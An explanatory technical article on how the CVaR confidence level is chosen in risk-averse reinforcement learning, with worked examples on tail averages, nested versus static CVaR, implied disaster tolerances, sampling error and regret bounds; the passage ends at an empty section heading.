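# Choosing the CVaR confidence level in risk-averse reinforcement learning

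## The confidence level and what it controls

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The return of an episode, which is one complete run, is the sum of its rewards, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. Most environments and many policies involve chance, so a single policy produces a distribution of returns. Standard reinforcement learning scores the policy by the mean of that distribution, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. The mean can be high even when a small share of episodes have very low returns.

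Risk-averse reinforcement learning replaces the mean return with another objective. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Someone has to choose α, which is called the confidence level, or level for short. At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean return and the agent is risk-neutral. As α falls towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst-case return, so a smaller α makes the agent more cautious.

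### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the return, the smallest value z such that at least a fraction α of outcomes are z or lower. CVaR is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, call the same quantity expected shortfall, with the sign reversed because they count losses. They estimate it from a sample by sorting the outcomes and averaging the lowest fraction α.

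Suppose that a policy runs for 100 episodes. Ninety return 10, eight return 0 and two return −100.

| Level α | Episodes in the average | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 100 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5 | worst 50 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.25 | worst 25 | 10 | −2 |
| 0.1 | worst 10 | 0 | −20 |
| 0.05 | worst 5 | 0 | −40 |
| 0.02 | worst 2 | −100 | −100 |

The policy is the same in every row, but its CVaR ranges from 7 to −100 depending on the level. An alternative policy that returns 3 in every episode has a CVaR of 3 at every level. The first policy scores higher than the alternative at α = 0.5 and lower at α = 0.25. For α ≥ 0.1, its CVaR is 10 − 3/α, so the two policies tie at α = 3/7, or about 0.43. Which policy ranks higher therefore depends on whether α is set above or below that point.

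VaR changes in jumps as the confidence level changes. It also does not depend on how bad the returns below it are, which is one of Acerbi and Tasche's criticisms of it. If the two disasters returned −1,000 instead of −100, VaR at α = 0.05 would still be 0, while CVaR would fall from −40 to −400.

Papers on reinforcement learning often write CVaR as E[R | R ≤ VaR], the mean of all returns R at or below VaR. This formula is correct when returns vary continuously. Acerbi and Tasche point out that it averages too many outcomes when some are tied at VaR. In the example at α = 0.05, VaR is 0 and ten episodes return 0 or less, so the formula gives −20, while the worst five episodes average −40. At α = 0.25 it averages all 100 episodes and gives 7 instead of −2. Counting only part of the tied group corrects this. Uryasev's lecture slides, *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)*, work through a case with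 six equally likely losses and a tail probability of 5/12, in which the two largest losses count in full and the third largest counts at half its probability.

### Two conventions for the same number

In finance, the confidence level α is usually the share of outcomes outside the tail. Uryasev treats outcomes as losses and divides by 1 − α, so his 95% confidence level corresponds to a tail fraction of 0.05. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), a paper on neural networks that learn to hedge financial risk, follows the same convention, minimising a CVaR of costs with 1 − α in the denominator.

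Like the notation, the term "confidence level" is ambiguous, because it can mean either the tail fraction or its complement. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) uses it for the tail fraction. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) connects the two usages by defining VaR at level α as the largest lower bound on the return that holds with confidence 1 − α. A tail fraction of 0.05 therefore corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.01 to 99%.

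*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses both conventions. It first defines CVaR as the mean of the worst fraction α of costs, but later gives a formula that averages the quantiles from α to 1. With the paper's setting of α = 0.05, the formula taken literally would average the highest 95% of costs, which is almost risk-neutral. The paper's description of the experiment makes clear that α = 0.05 refers to the worst 5%.

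### The variational formula

CVaR has a second definition that does not require anyone to find the tail first:

CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − R, 0)] }

The variable η is a trial threshold. The expectation is the average shortfall below η, with episodes above η counting as zero, and it is multiplied by 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05. The maximum is the CVaR, and the η that attains it is the VaR. The formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, whose technique finds VaR and optimises CVaR in a single calculation.

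For the 100 episodes at α = 0.05, η = 0 gives an average shortfall of 2, so the expression equals 0 − 2/0.05 = −40. Raising η to 10 increases the average shortfall to 3 and gives 10 − 3/0.05 = −50. Lowering η to −100 removes the shortfall but gives −100. The expression is largest at η = 0, which is the VaR in the table. At α = 0.1, every η from 0 to 10 is optimal and gives −20. Such ties caused the optimal threshold to overstate VaR in several of Uryasev's runs of an index-tracking problem.

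For a fixed threshold η, the remaining objective is an ordinary expectation, which standard learning methods can handle. A learner can therefore improve the policy and the threshold together.

### Where the level enters training

Most methods belong to one of two families, and α does a different job in each.

A policy gradient method adjusts a policy's parameters to make actions from good episodes more probable and actions from bad ones less probable. The CVaR policy gradient of Tamar and colleagues does this using only the worst fraction α of episodes. It runs N episodes, sorts them by return and takes the return in position αN (rounded up) as its estimate of VaR. It drops every episode above that value, weights each remaining one by its return minus VaR, and divides the sum by αN. At α = 0.05, a batch of 400 episodes leaves 20 to learn from. Tamar and colleagues show that without subtracting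 VaR, the estimate does not converge to the true gradient however many episodes it uses, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

In the running example, the level determines which episodes receive nonzero weight. At α = 0.05, VaR is 0, so the two disasters receive a weight of −100 each and the episodes that returned 0 receive none. At α = 0.5, VaR is 10, so the disasters receive −110 each and the eight episodes that returned 0 receive −10 each. Training therefore also discourages mediocre results.

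The second family uses a critic, a learned estimate of the return that follows a given action in a given state. A distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of that return. The implicit quantile network in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) takes a fraction between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the corresponding quantile. To compare actions, a risk-neutral agent draws 32 fractions uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and averages their quantiles. An agent that maximizes CVaR draws the fractions between 0 and α instead. The critic still learns all the quantiles, from both good and bad episodes. The level affects only the choice of action, both in the environment and in the critic's training targets.

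### Objectives and constraints

So far, α has been part of the objective that training maximises. Tamar and colleagues also mention the alternative of maximising the mean return while keeping CVaR above some floor b. This constraint requires choosing both α and b, and either value is hard to interpret without the other.

In one version of a grid maze experiment by McCarthy and colleagues, an agent can take a short path past a spot where a guard stands in 10% of episodes. The short path costs 2 without the guard and 20 with the guard, while a longer path always costs 4. The limit on the CVaR of cost is 5, at α = 0.05. The short path costs only 3.8 on average, but its worst 5% of episodes all cost 20, so the constraint rules it out. The same limit rules it out at every level below 0.6, so an agent that solved the problem exactly would take the long path at both α = 0.05 and α = 0.5. When CVaR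 is the objective rather than a constraint, every change of level changes the score. If the limit is raised from 5 to 8, the short path becomes acceptable at α = 0.3.

McCarthy and colleagues describe their setting as keeping the cost within 5 in 95% of episodes, but the CVaR constraint is stricter than that. If the guard appeared in only 4% of episodes, the short path would meet the limit in 96% of them, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 would be 16.4.

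### One tail per episode or one per step

The CVaR policy gradient applies CVaR once, to the return of the whole episode. This is static CVaR. Nested CVaR applies the measure again at every step, to a quantity that already contains the CVaR of the next step. For rewards R₀, R₁ and R₂ and discount γ, the two are:

- static: CVaR_α[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂]
- nested: CVaR_α[R₀ + γ CVaR_α[R₁ + γ CVaR_α[R₂]]]

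Static CVaR is easy to interpret because it is the mean outcome over the worst share of runs. But it is time-inconsistent, so its ranking of two plans may reverse when they are re-evaluated halfway through an episode. Nested CVaR avoids such reversals, but *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes nested measures as typically hard to interpret, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that they can be much more conservative.

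Nested CVaR is more cautious than static CVaR because it applies the tail average again at every step. Suppose that a loss of 5 requires two independent pieces of bad luck, each with probability 0.1, so that it happens in one episode out of 100. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 averages over the worst 10% of episodes, and the loss occurs in a tenth of those, so the gamble's value is −0.5. Under nested CVaR at the same level, bad luck fills the entire tail at both steps, so the value is −5, as if the loss were certain. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a similar example, in which an agent using nested CVaR at α = 0.1 accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares the measures at a single value of α in a grid world with a lava pit, where the nested policy makes by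 far the widest detour.

However, static CVaR can sometimes give the lower value. Gagne and Dayan also consider a chain in which each step carries a 5% risk of ending the episode before a reward of 1. At α = 0.3, nested CVaR raises the risk per step to 5%/0.3, about 17%, so the value three steps from the reward is 0.58. Static CVaR uses the total risk over the three steps, 14.3%, which is nearly half of the 30% tail, so the value is 0.52.

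To carry out the plan that was best at the start under a static level, the agent has to act as though α changed with the outcomes so far. In the lava world, it takes more risk early and, once past the first danger, behaves as if α had fallen. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* notes that working out this sequence of levels is not trivial. Agents with a distributional critic often use a simpler method, applying the same α to the future return at every decision. Gagne and Dayan call this fixed CVaR, and it is time-inconsistent.

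### What the tail consists of

In most work on games and robots, the worst fraction is a fraction of episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) separates two sources of variation in episode returns: the conditions the environment imposes, such as a guard on the short path, and the agent's own actions, which are partly random during training. A low return may result from bad conditions or a bad choice, and the tail includes both kinds of episode.

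*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) takes the tail over environments instead. The designer does not know the environment's true parameters, so CVaR is applied to the policy's value across a probability distribution over them. The paper calls the level β and uses α for the policy's parameters. The difference can be large. When the policy's value in each environment is its mean return, and the policy of the running example meets disaster in 2% of episodes in every environment, that value is always 7, so CVaR is 7 at any level. If the disasters all come from 2% of the possible environments, CVaR at α = 0.02 is −100.

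With language models, the tail can be the worst answers to a single prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer with a learned reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. It takes the CVaR over the answers the model might give to a prompt, then averages over prompts. Because that average is risk-neutral, a prompt that always produces a harmful answer gets no extra weight, however small α is. A level of 0.1 in that paper is therefore a fraction of a different population than in a maze experiment.

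All these definitions allow any α above 0 and up to 1, and nothing in them is a reason to prefer one value to another. Liu and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. They find no procedure for choosing the level that is universally accepted across the fields that use CVaR.

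## What a chosen level implies about rare disasters

With α = 0.05, the agent maximizes its average return over the worst 5% of episodes. This does not mean that the designer is willing to accept a crash in 5% of episodes.

Policy A returns 10 in most episodes, but with probability p it ends in disaster and returns −1000. Policy B always returns 8. If α is at least p, the worst fraction α of A's episodes includes every disaster, and good episodes fill the remaining α − p. The CVaR of A is therefore:

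CVaR_α(A) = [−1000p + 10(α − p)] / α = 10 − 1010p/α

B has a CVaR of 8 at every level, so an agent that maximises CVaR chooses A when p is below 2α/1010. At α = 0.05, this limit is about 1 in 10,100. The agent therefore chooses A if the probability of disaster is 1 in 100,000, which gives A a CVaR of 9.8, but chooses B if it is 1 in 1,000, which gives A a CVaR of −10.2, even though both probabilities are far below 5%. This calculation assumes that the agent knows p, but learning such small probabilities from experience takes a very large number of episodes.

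### How the stakes change the tolerated probability

Let G be the return of a good episode under the risky policy, D the return of a disaster and S the return of the safe policy. The agent takes the risk when p is below

α × (G − S) / (G − D)

The numerator is the gain from taking the risk, and the denominator is how much worse a disaster is than a good episode. The table varies one quantity at a time and keeps G at 10.

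| Level α | Safe return | Disaster return | Highest tolerated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −1000 | 1 in 505 |
| 0.05 | 8 | −1000 | 1 in 10,100 |
| 0.01 | 8 | −1000 | 1 in 50,500 |
| 0.05 | 5 | −1000 | 1 in 4,040 |
| 0.05 | 9.9 | −1000 | 1 in 202,000 |
| 0.05 | 8 | −100 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.05 | 8 | −1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million |

At α = 0.05, the tolerated probability of disaster ranges from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. For a single pair of policies, a designer could choose α to match a tolerated probability. A limit of 1 in a million between A and B would require an α of about 0.0005. But if B returned 9.9, the same α would put the limit at 1 in 20 million. Even a level inferred from people's choices between gambles implies a different tolerated probability whenever the stakes change.

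The formula also shows that increasing the penalty has the same effect on the limit as lowering α, as long as p is no greater than α. A risk-neutral agent would have the same limit of 1 in 10,100 if the loss from a disaster were 20 times as large, which means a return of −20,190 instead of −1000. Whoever writes the reward function therefore influences the agent's tolerance for disaster as much as whoever sets α.

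### Saturation at small levels

When α is at or below p, the worst fraction α of outcomes consists entirely of disasters, so CVaR is −1000 no matter how far p exceeds α. The table gives the CVaR of policy A.

| Probability of disaster | α = 0.25 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 7.98 | −0.1 | −40.5 | −495 |
| 0.2% | 1.92 | −30.4 | −192 | −1000 |
| 1% | −30.4 | −192 | −1000 | −1000 |
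| 5% | −192 | −1000 | −1000 | −1000 |

At α = 0.001, a policy with a 0.2% chance of disaster scores the same as one with a 5% chance. This does no harm if policy B is available, because B scores higher than both. It matters when every available policy carries some risk, as may be the case for a robot on rough ground. If the safest policy falls in 0.2% of episodes, an agent with α = 0.001 will not favor it over one that falls in 5%. How well the other episodes go doesn't affect the agent's choice either.

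CVaR can separate two policies that risk the same disaster only if α is larger than the smaller of their disaster probabilities. A designer who lowers α out of concern about disasters can therefore end up with an agent that ignores how often they happen. The agent would still distinguish disasters by severity, since a return of −2000 scores below −1000 at any α.

### The level as a limit on model error

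CVaR has a third definition, known as the dual form. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give it for returns as follows:

CVaR_α(R) = min over w of E[w · R], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

CVaR is the lowest mean that reweighting the probabilities of outcomes can produce. Each probability is multiplied by a weight, which may make bad outcomes more likely and good ones less likely. No weight may exceed 1/α, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. Godbout and Durand describe 1/α as a perturbation budget, which is smallest at α = 1 and grows as α falls.

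For policy A with p = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the largest permitted weight is 20, so the disaster's probability rises from 0.1% to 2% and good episodes make up the other 98%. The mean is then 0.02 × (−1000) + 0.98 × 10 = −10.2, the same CVaR as before. An agent with α = 0.05 thus compares A with B as a risk-neutral agent would if disasters were 20 times as common. Saturation occurs when p is α or more because the permitted weight is then enough to make disaster certain, and a larger weight changes nothing.

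Chow, Tamar and colleagues extend this result to decisions over many steps in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). They let an adversary multiply the probability of each transition from one state to the next, as long as the product of the multipliers along any complete episode is at most 1/α. They prove that the worst mean the adversary can cause equals the static CVaR. A policy that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05 therefore has the best guaranteed mean across all environments in which no episode is more than 20 times as likely as in the model.

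A designer can therefore choose α without deciding how much risk is tolerable. If they train an agent in a simulator and believe that no outcome is more than K times as likely in reality as in the simulator, they can set α = 1/K.

*The Axiomatic Trader* (Li, 2026) applies this reasoning to choosing trading strategies. Li divides the historical record into blocks of equal length and assumes that the future will repeat them in different proportions, with no block recurring more than Λ times as often as it did in the past. Then the worst expected future loss equals the CVaR of the block losses at α = 1/Λ. In one of Li's examples, the first strategy earns 1 in all market conditions. The second earns 1.5 in the conditions that made up 90% of the past and loses 4 in the remaining 10%. Their historical averages are close, at 1 and 0.95. If Λ is 4, the bad conditions could make up 40% of the future,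 and the second strategy would then lose 0.7 on average.

Li also suggests that a trader choose Λ by picking the worst stretch in the data, such as the months around the end of 2008, and considering how much more often a similar stretch might occur over the next decade. A trader who would not be shocked by four times the past rate should use a Λ of at least 4, and so an α of at most 0.25.

### Why the belief is hard to justify

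Past data cannot confirm the trader's answer. Li proves that past data can set a lower bound on Λ but never an upper bound, because the future may contain conditions that the past did not. Ranking strategies by their average past performance, without specifying Λ, amounts to assuming that Λ = 1.

Robotics has a similar difficulty. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) train four-legged robots in simulation for use on unfamiliar ground. They expect any level chosen in advance to be miscalibrated, because the designer does not know where the robot will operate. Suppose a simulated robot falls in 0.1% of episodes and the real one falls in 3%. The right multiplier for falls is then 30, but the designer can learn this only by testing the real robot, and could then use the results to correct the simulator directly instead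 of guarding against its error.

A single α also applies the same maximum multiplier to every outcome. A designer might trust the simulator's estimate of a common stumble to within a factor of 2, which implies α = 0.5, but trust its estimate of a rare collapse only to within a factor of 1,000, which implies α = 0.001. Li notes that a trader could in principle set a separate limit for each market condition, and that a single Λ is the special case in which all the limits are equal.

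The multiplier also depends on the unit of time. In Li's analysis, longer blocks average good and bad days together, so their results vary less and the same Λ gives less protection. If market conditions have a persistence of 60 trading days and block results follow a normal distribution, Λ = 4 (α = 0.25) on 60-day blocks is equivalent to Λ = 2.99 (α of about 0.33) on single days. On 252-day blocks, about one trading year, it is equivalent to a single-day Λ of 1.92 (α of about 0.52).

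Finally, no multiplier can raise a probability of zero, so the weights affect only events that are possible in the model, as Godbout and Durand point out. Li illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which a farmer feeds every morning until the day he kills it. The chicken's record contains no slaughter, so no finite Λ would have prepared it. Similarly, if a simulator cannot produce a certain kind of accident, an agent trained in it will ignore that accident at every α. Lowering α towards 0 protects against the worst outcome in the model, which may be much milder than the worst outcome in reality.

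### From a level to a probability of failure

CVaR implies a limit on the probability of failure if the designer also specifies a threshold b, below which a return counts as a failure. If a policy's CVaR at level α is at least b, the probability of a return below b is less than α. Otherwise, the worst fraction α of its episodes would all return less than b, and their average, which is the CVaR, would also be below b.

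Zeng and Dixit state this result for b = 0, but for returns at or below 0 instead of strictly below 0. Their version holds when returns have a continuous distribution, but it can fail otherwise. For example, a policy that always returns 0 has a CVaR of 0, and all its returns are at or below 0.

Engineers use the same relationship. In *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues, 2021), a design fails when a quantity such as the load on a structure exceeds a threshold. A design that keeps the CVaR of that quantity within the threshold also meets the corresponding limit on the probability of failure, usually with a margin.

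For policy A, the margin can be very large. At α = 0.05, requiring CVaR to be at least b allows the following probabilities of disaster.

| Threshold b | Highest allowed probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10,100 |
| 0 | 1 in 2,020 |
| −500 | 2.5% |
| −900 | 4.5% |
| −1000 | any |

With b = 0, the general result guarantees only that fewer than 5% of episodes are disasters, but the constraint keeps them below 1 in 2,020. The highest allowed probability approaches 5% only as b falls toward −1000. So α is close to the highest allowed probability of disaster when b is just above the return of a disaster and all disasters are equally bad. If some were worse, the constraint would allow fewer disasters.

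A threshold is useful only if it stays fixed at a meaningful value. Zeng and Dixit maximise the mean return subject to a floor on CVaR, but at each update they reset the floor to 30% of the policy's current VaR plus 70% of the previous floor. The policy must therefore keep improving its worst episodes as the robot improves. Because the floor depends on how well the policy already performs, it does not limit the probability of any particular kind of accident.

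### From a threshold to a level

A designer can also choose the threshold first and derive the level from it. In *Buffered probability of exceedance*, Mafusalov and Uryasev (2018) study the probability of a tail whose average equals a given threshold b. They define this probability for losses. For returns, it is the α at which CVaR equals b, provided that b lies between the worst return and the mean.

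*Minimizing Buffered Probability of Exceedance by Progressive Hedging* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2019) gives an example with hurricanes that make landfall in the United States. About 4% of them cause more than $50 billion in damage, which is the ordinary probability of exceeding that amount. The worst 10% cause $50 billion on average, so the buffered probability is 10%. The ratio of the buffered probability to the ordinary one depends on the distribution of losses. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite a result that it is e, or about 2.7, when losses follow an exponential distribution.

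For policy A with p = 0.001 and a threshold of 0, the ratio is 101. One disaster at −1000 cancels 100 good episodes at 10, so the tail that averages 0 contains 10.1% of all episodes. If the disaster returned −100 instead, the buffered probability would be 1.1%. The ordinary probability of a return below 0 is 0.1% in both cases.

Mafusalov and Uryasev show that minimising the buffered probability and optimising CVaR give the same set of solutions. Policy A has p = 0.001. A more careful policy, C, returns 5 in good episodes and has a disaster in 1 of every 10,000 episodes.

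| Threshold | Buffered probability for A | Buffered probability for C | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 2.0% | C |
| 6 | 25.3% | 100% | A |

With a threshold of 0, C has the lower buffered probability. C is also better under CVaR at α = 0.02, where it scores about 0 and A scores about −40. With a threshold of 6, A is better, and the implied level is about 0.25. C's buffered probability is then 100% because even its mean return is below 6. The designer now chooses a threshold instead of α, and which policy is better depends on that threshold.

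A buffered probability is less sensitive than an ordinary probability to small errors in the threshold. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of a loss that is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. As the threshold rises from just below 0 to 0, the ordinary probability of exceeding it drops from 20% to 10%, while the buffered probability stays close to 30%.

Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend fixing either the confidence level or the threshold, whichever the designers can agree on. If they agree on how reliable a structure should be but not on the stress at which it fails, they can fix the level and use CVaR as a cautious estimate of that stress. If they have a definite threshold, such as a budget, they can fix that instead. In engineering, regulators sometimes set the threshold from industry standards.

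Returns in reinforcement learning rarely have such an external reference. The reward in Zeng and Dixit's experiments is a weighted sum of nine terms, including how closely the robot follows the commanded speed, how much torque it uses and how level its body stays. None of the terms measures damage. The same total can result from slow walking, wasted effort or an early fall, so a threshold on the return does not correspond to a particular accident. Before using either a CVaR constraint or a buffered probability to draw conclusions about catastrophes, the designer has to decide how much a catastrophe should lower the return.

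### Levels that apply at every step

All of these calculations use static CVaR. Nested CVaR gives more weight to disasters that require several unlucky events, and the dual form shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose a disaster requires two unlucky steps in a row, each with probability 1 in 200, and the returns are those of policy A. Static CVaR at α = 0.05 raises the probability of disaster by a factor of 20, from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 2,000. This gives a value of 9.5, so the agent takes the risk instead of choosing policy B. Nested CVaR raises the probability of each unlucky step by a factor of 20, to 1 in 10. The disaster then has probability 1 in 100 and the value is −0.1, so the agent chooses B.

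The difference arises because the static measure limits the product of the multipliers over a whole episode to 20. Chow and colleagues keep track of how much of this limit remains. After each step, they multiply the current level by the multiplier on the transition that occurred to get the level for the rest of the episode. In the example, the first unlucky step uses the full multiplier of 20, so the level rises from 0.05 to 1 and the second step keeps its ordinary probability.

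Nested CVaR at α = 0.05 can multiply the probability of an event by up to 20 at each step, so over 20 steps the combined multiplier can reach 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶. It gets that high only if the disaster requires an unlucky event with a probability of 5% or less at every step. If each event had a probability of exactly 5%, nested CVaR would treat the disaster as certain, although its actual probability would be about 10⁻²⁶.

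When one unlucky step is enough to cause the disaster, the two measures nearly agree. If each of 20 steps carries a risk of 1 in 200,000, both raise the total probability from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. The disaster probability a nested agent tolerates therefore depends on how many unlucky steps the disaster requires.

Two policies with the same distribution of returns can have different nested CVaRs. *RA-PbRL* (2024), a paper on learning from human preferences, constructs such a pair. Both policies have a static CVaR of 0.41, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36. A nested CVaR level therefore does not correspond to a fixed share of episodes. *Martingale Characterizations of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2018) shows that static CVaR can bound nested CVaR. One such bound follows from the dual form: nested CVaR at level α over T steps is at least the static CVaR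 at level α^T. For α = 0.05 and 20 steps, α^T is so small that the bound is close to the worst case.

Other per-step measures do not compound this way. Yu and Shen (2023), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, also set α to 0.05 at every step, but they apply CVaR to each step's reward separately and weight earlier events by their ordinary probabilities. Their objective mixes this CVaR with the mean. If the loss from the disaster that requires two unlucky steps arrives on the second step, the CVaR part alone multiplies its probability by 20, as static CVaR does. If the loss arrives one step later, when it is already unavoidable, the CVaR part does not multiply its probability at all.

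## Theorems on the cost of learning at small levels

A lower α leaves the learner with fewer episodes from the tail that CVaR averages. For the CVaR policy gradient, a batch of N episodes has αN in the tail, a number called the effective sample size. In a batch of 400, it falls from 20 at α = 0.05 to 4 at α = 0.01. The episode whose return serves as VaR has zero weight, so at most 19 episodes change the policy at α = 0.05 and at most 3 at α = 0.01. With the same batch size, an α of 0.0025 or below leaves only the VaR episode, so the update is always zero.

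### Rare disasters in small samples

A disaster with a probability of 1 in 100,000 appears on average once in 250 batches of 400 episodes. Suppose that all other episodes return 10, as with policy A above. In a batch without a disaster, VaR is 10 and every episode has a weight of zero, so the policy doesn't change. In a batch with one disaster, that episode has a weight of −1010, which the method divides by the effective sample size to get −50.5 at α = 0.05 and −252.5 at α = 0.01. Lowering α makes the correction larger but no more frequent. In one experiment, Greenberg and colleagues train for 250 batches of this size, and a run of that length has a 37% chance of containing no such disaster.

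The sampling error is still large when disasters are more common. If 1% of A's episodes are disasters, a batch contains four on average, and A's CVaR at α = 0.05 is −192. Each disaster in the batch lowers the CVaR estimate by 50.5. The number of disasters has a standard deviation of about 2, so the estimate is typically off by about 100. An estimate of the mean from the same batch is typically off by about 5, which is smaller by a factor of 1/α = 20.

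Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, also find that CVaR estimates become unstable when the tail fraction is small. To limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a budget, they use the mean and variance of the whole batch instead of its tail. Cantelli's inequality bounds that probability using only the mean and variance, whatever the cost distribution. For a limit of 5%, the mean cost must be at least 4.4 standard deviations below the budget, and for 1%, at least 9.9. Every episode now contributes to the estimates, but this constraint is stricter than the corresponding CVaR constraint. It also works best when costs are frequent, because a disaster missing from the batch affects neither the mean nor the variance.

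Measuring the CVaR of a finished policy is subject to the same sampling error. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) note that an accurate estimate can require many resource-intensive runs. Their method applies when an evaluator can sample parts of a process separately. It uses a pilot model to find the parts whose uncertainty affects CVaR most, then allocates more of the remaining sampling budget to them.

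A distributional critic learns from all episodes but may describe the tail coarsely. Of M equally spaced quantiles, only about αM lie in the worst fraction α. With 200 quantiles, that is 10 at α = 0.05 and 2 at α = 0.01. If each quantile sits in the middle of its interval, the lowest one marks the upper boundary of the worst 0.25% of outcomes. Policy A has a 0.1% chance of disaster, which is below that level, so all 200 quantiles equal 10. The critic's CVaR estimate for A at α = 0.05 is therefore 10, while the true value is −10.2. An agent with this critic would choose A over policy B, which always returns 8, and more training would not correct the mistake.

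The implicit quantile network of Dabney and colleagues draws new fractions at each decision instead of using a fixed grid. But if it draws 32 fractions between 0 and 0.05, there is a 52% chance that none falls in the worst 0.1%. Even a perfectly trained network would miss the disaster in about half of its decisions.

### Regret in bandits and tabular problems

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proves a limit on how fast any algorithm can learn at a given α. It starts with bandits, which are single-step problems, with A possible actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The regret is the total amount, over K episodes, by which the CVaR of the chosen actions falls short of the best action's CVaR.

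For any algorithm and any α below 0.5, there is a bandit problem in which the expected regret is at least proportional to √(AK/α), once K is large enough. The average regret per episode is then at least proportional to √(A/(αK)). Reducing it to a given value therefore takes 1/α times as many episodes as it would for a risk-neutral learner, which is 20 times as many at α = 0.05 and 100 times at α = 0.01.

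The proof uses two actions that are hard to tell apart. Suppose both return either 1 or 0, and α = 0.05. The first returns 0 in 5% of episodes, so its CVaR is 0. The second returns 0 in 4.5% of episodes, so a tenth of its tail consists of returns of 1 and its CVaR is 0.1. Telling them apart takes on the order of 2,000 samples. At α = 0.01, the same difference in CVaR corresponds to returning 0 in 1% and 0.9% of episodes, and telling these apart takes on the order of 10,000 samples.

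Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that favours actions it has tried less often. For any reward distribution, its regret matches this lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that becomes negligible as K grows.

The next case is a tabular problem with S states, A actions and several steps per episode, where each episode's return lies between 0 and 1. The agent knows the reward distributions but has to learn how actions lead from one state to the next. The lower bound becomes √(SAK/α), because the hardest of these problems behave like very large bandits. However, the best upper bound Wang and colleagues prove for all return distributions is √(SAK)/α. They match the lower bound only by assuming that returns vary continuously, with a density that never drops below some positive value.

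To estimate CVaR, the algorithm picks a threshold η from the variational formula in each episode and measures the shortfall below η. If η is close to the true VaR, only about a fraction α of episodes have any shortfall, so the variance of the shortfall is at most about α. Assuming a continuous distribution helps because it guarantees that a nearly optimal η is close to VaR. Without this guarantee, Wang and colleagues could only bound the variance by 1.

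Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removes the assumption without changing the algorithm. Because returns are never negative, a threshold of 0 has no shortfall and scores 0 in the variational formula. The threshold η that the algorithm picks must score at least as well, so its estimated average shortfall is at most αη, which is at most α because η is at most 1. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed its mean and is therefore at most α plus an estimation error, whatever the value of η.

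The table compares the leading terms. Its last two columns give the number of episodes each term implies, divided by the number it implies at α = 1.

| Result | Condition on returns | Leading term | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, Wang and colleagues | none | √(SAK/α) | 20 | 100 |
| Upper bound, Wang and colleagues | none | √(SAK)/α | 400 | 10,000 |
| Upper bound, Wang and colleagues | continuous, with a minimum density | √(SAK/α) | 20 | 100 |
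| Upper bound, Chen | none | √(SAK/α) | 20 | 100 |

These multipliers apply to very long runs. Chen's bound also has terms proportional to 1/α that can dominate until the number of episodes K reaches about S²A²H⁴/α², for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is about 6 billion episodes at α = 0.05 and 160 billion at α = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. For shorter runs, the bound may grow faster than 1/α as α shrinks.

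Regret at each level compares the agent with the best policy for that level, so a lower regret bound at α = 0.05 than at α = 0.01 is not a reason to choose 0.05. A policy with no regret at 0.05 may do badly at 0.01. Designers who have another reason to choose a level can use the bounds to estimate how many episodes the agent needs to learn at that level.

### Nested CVaR and the horizon

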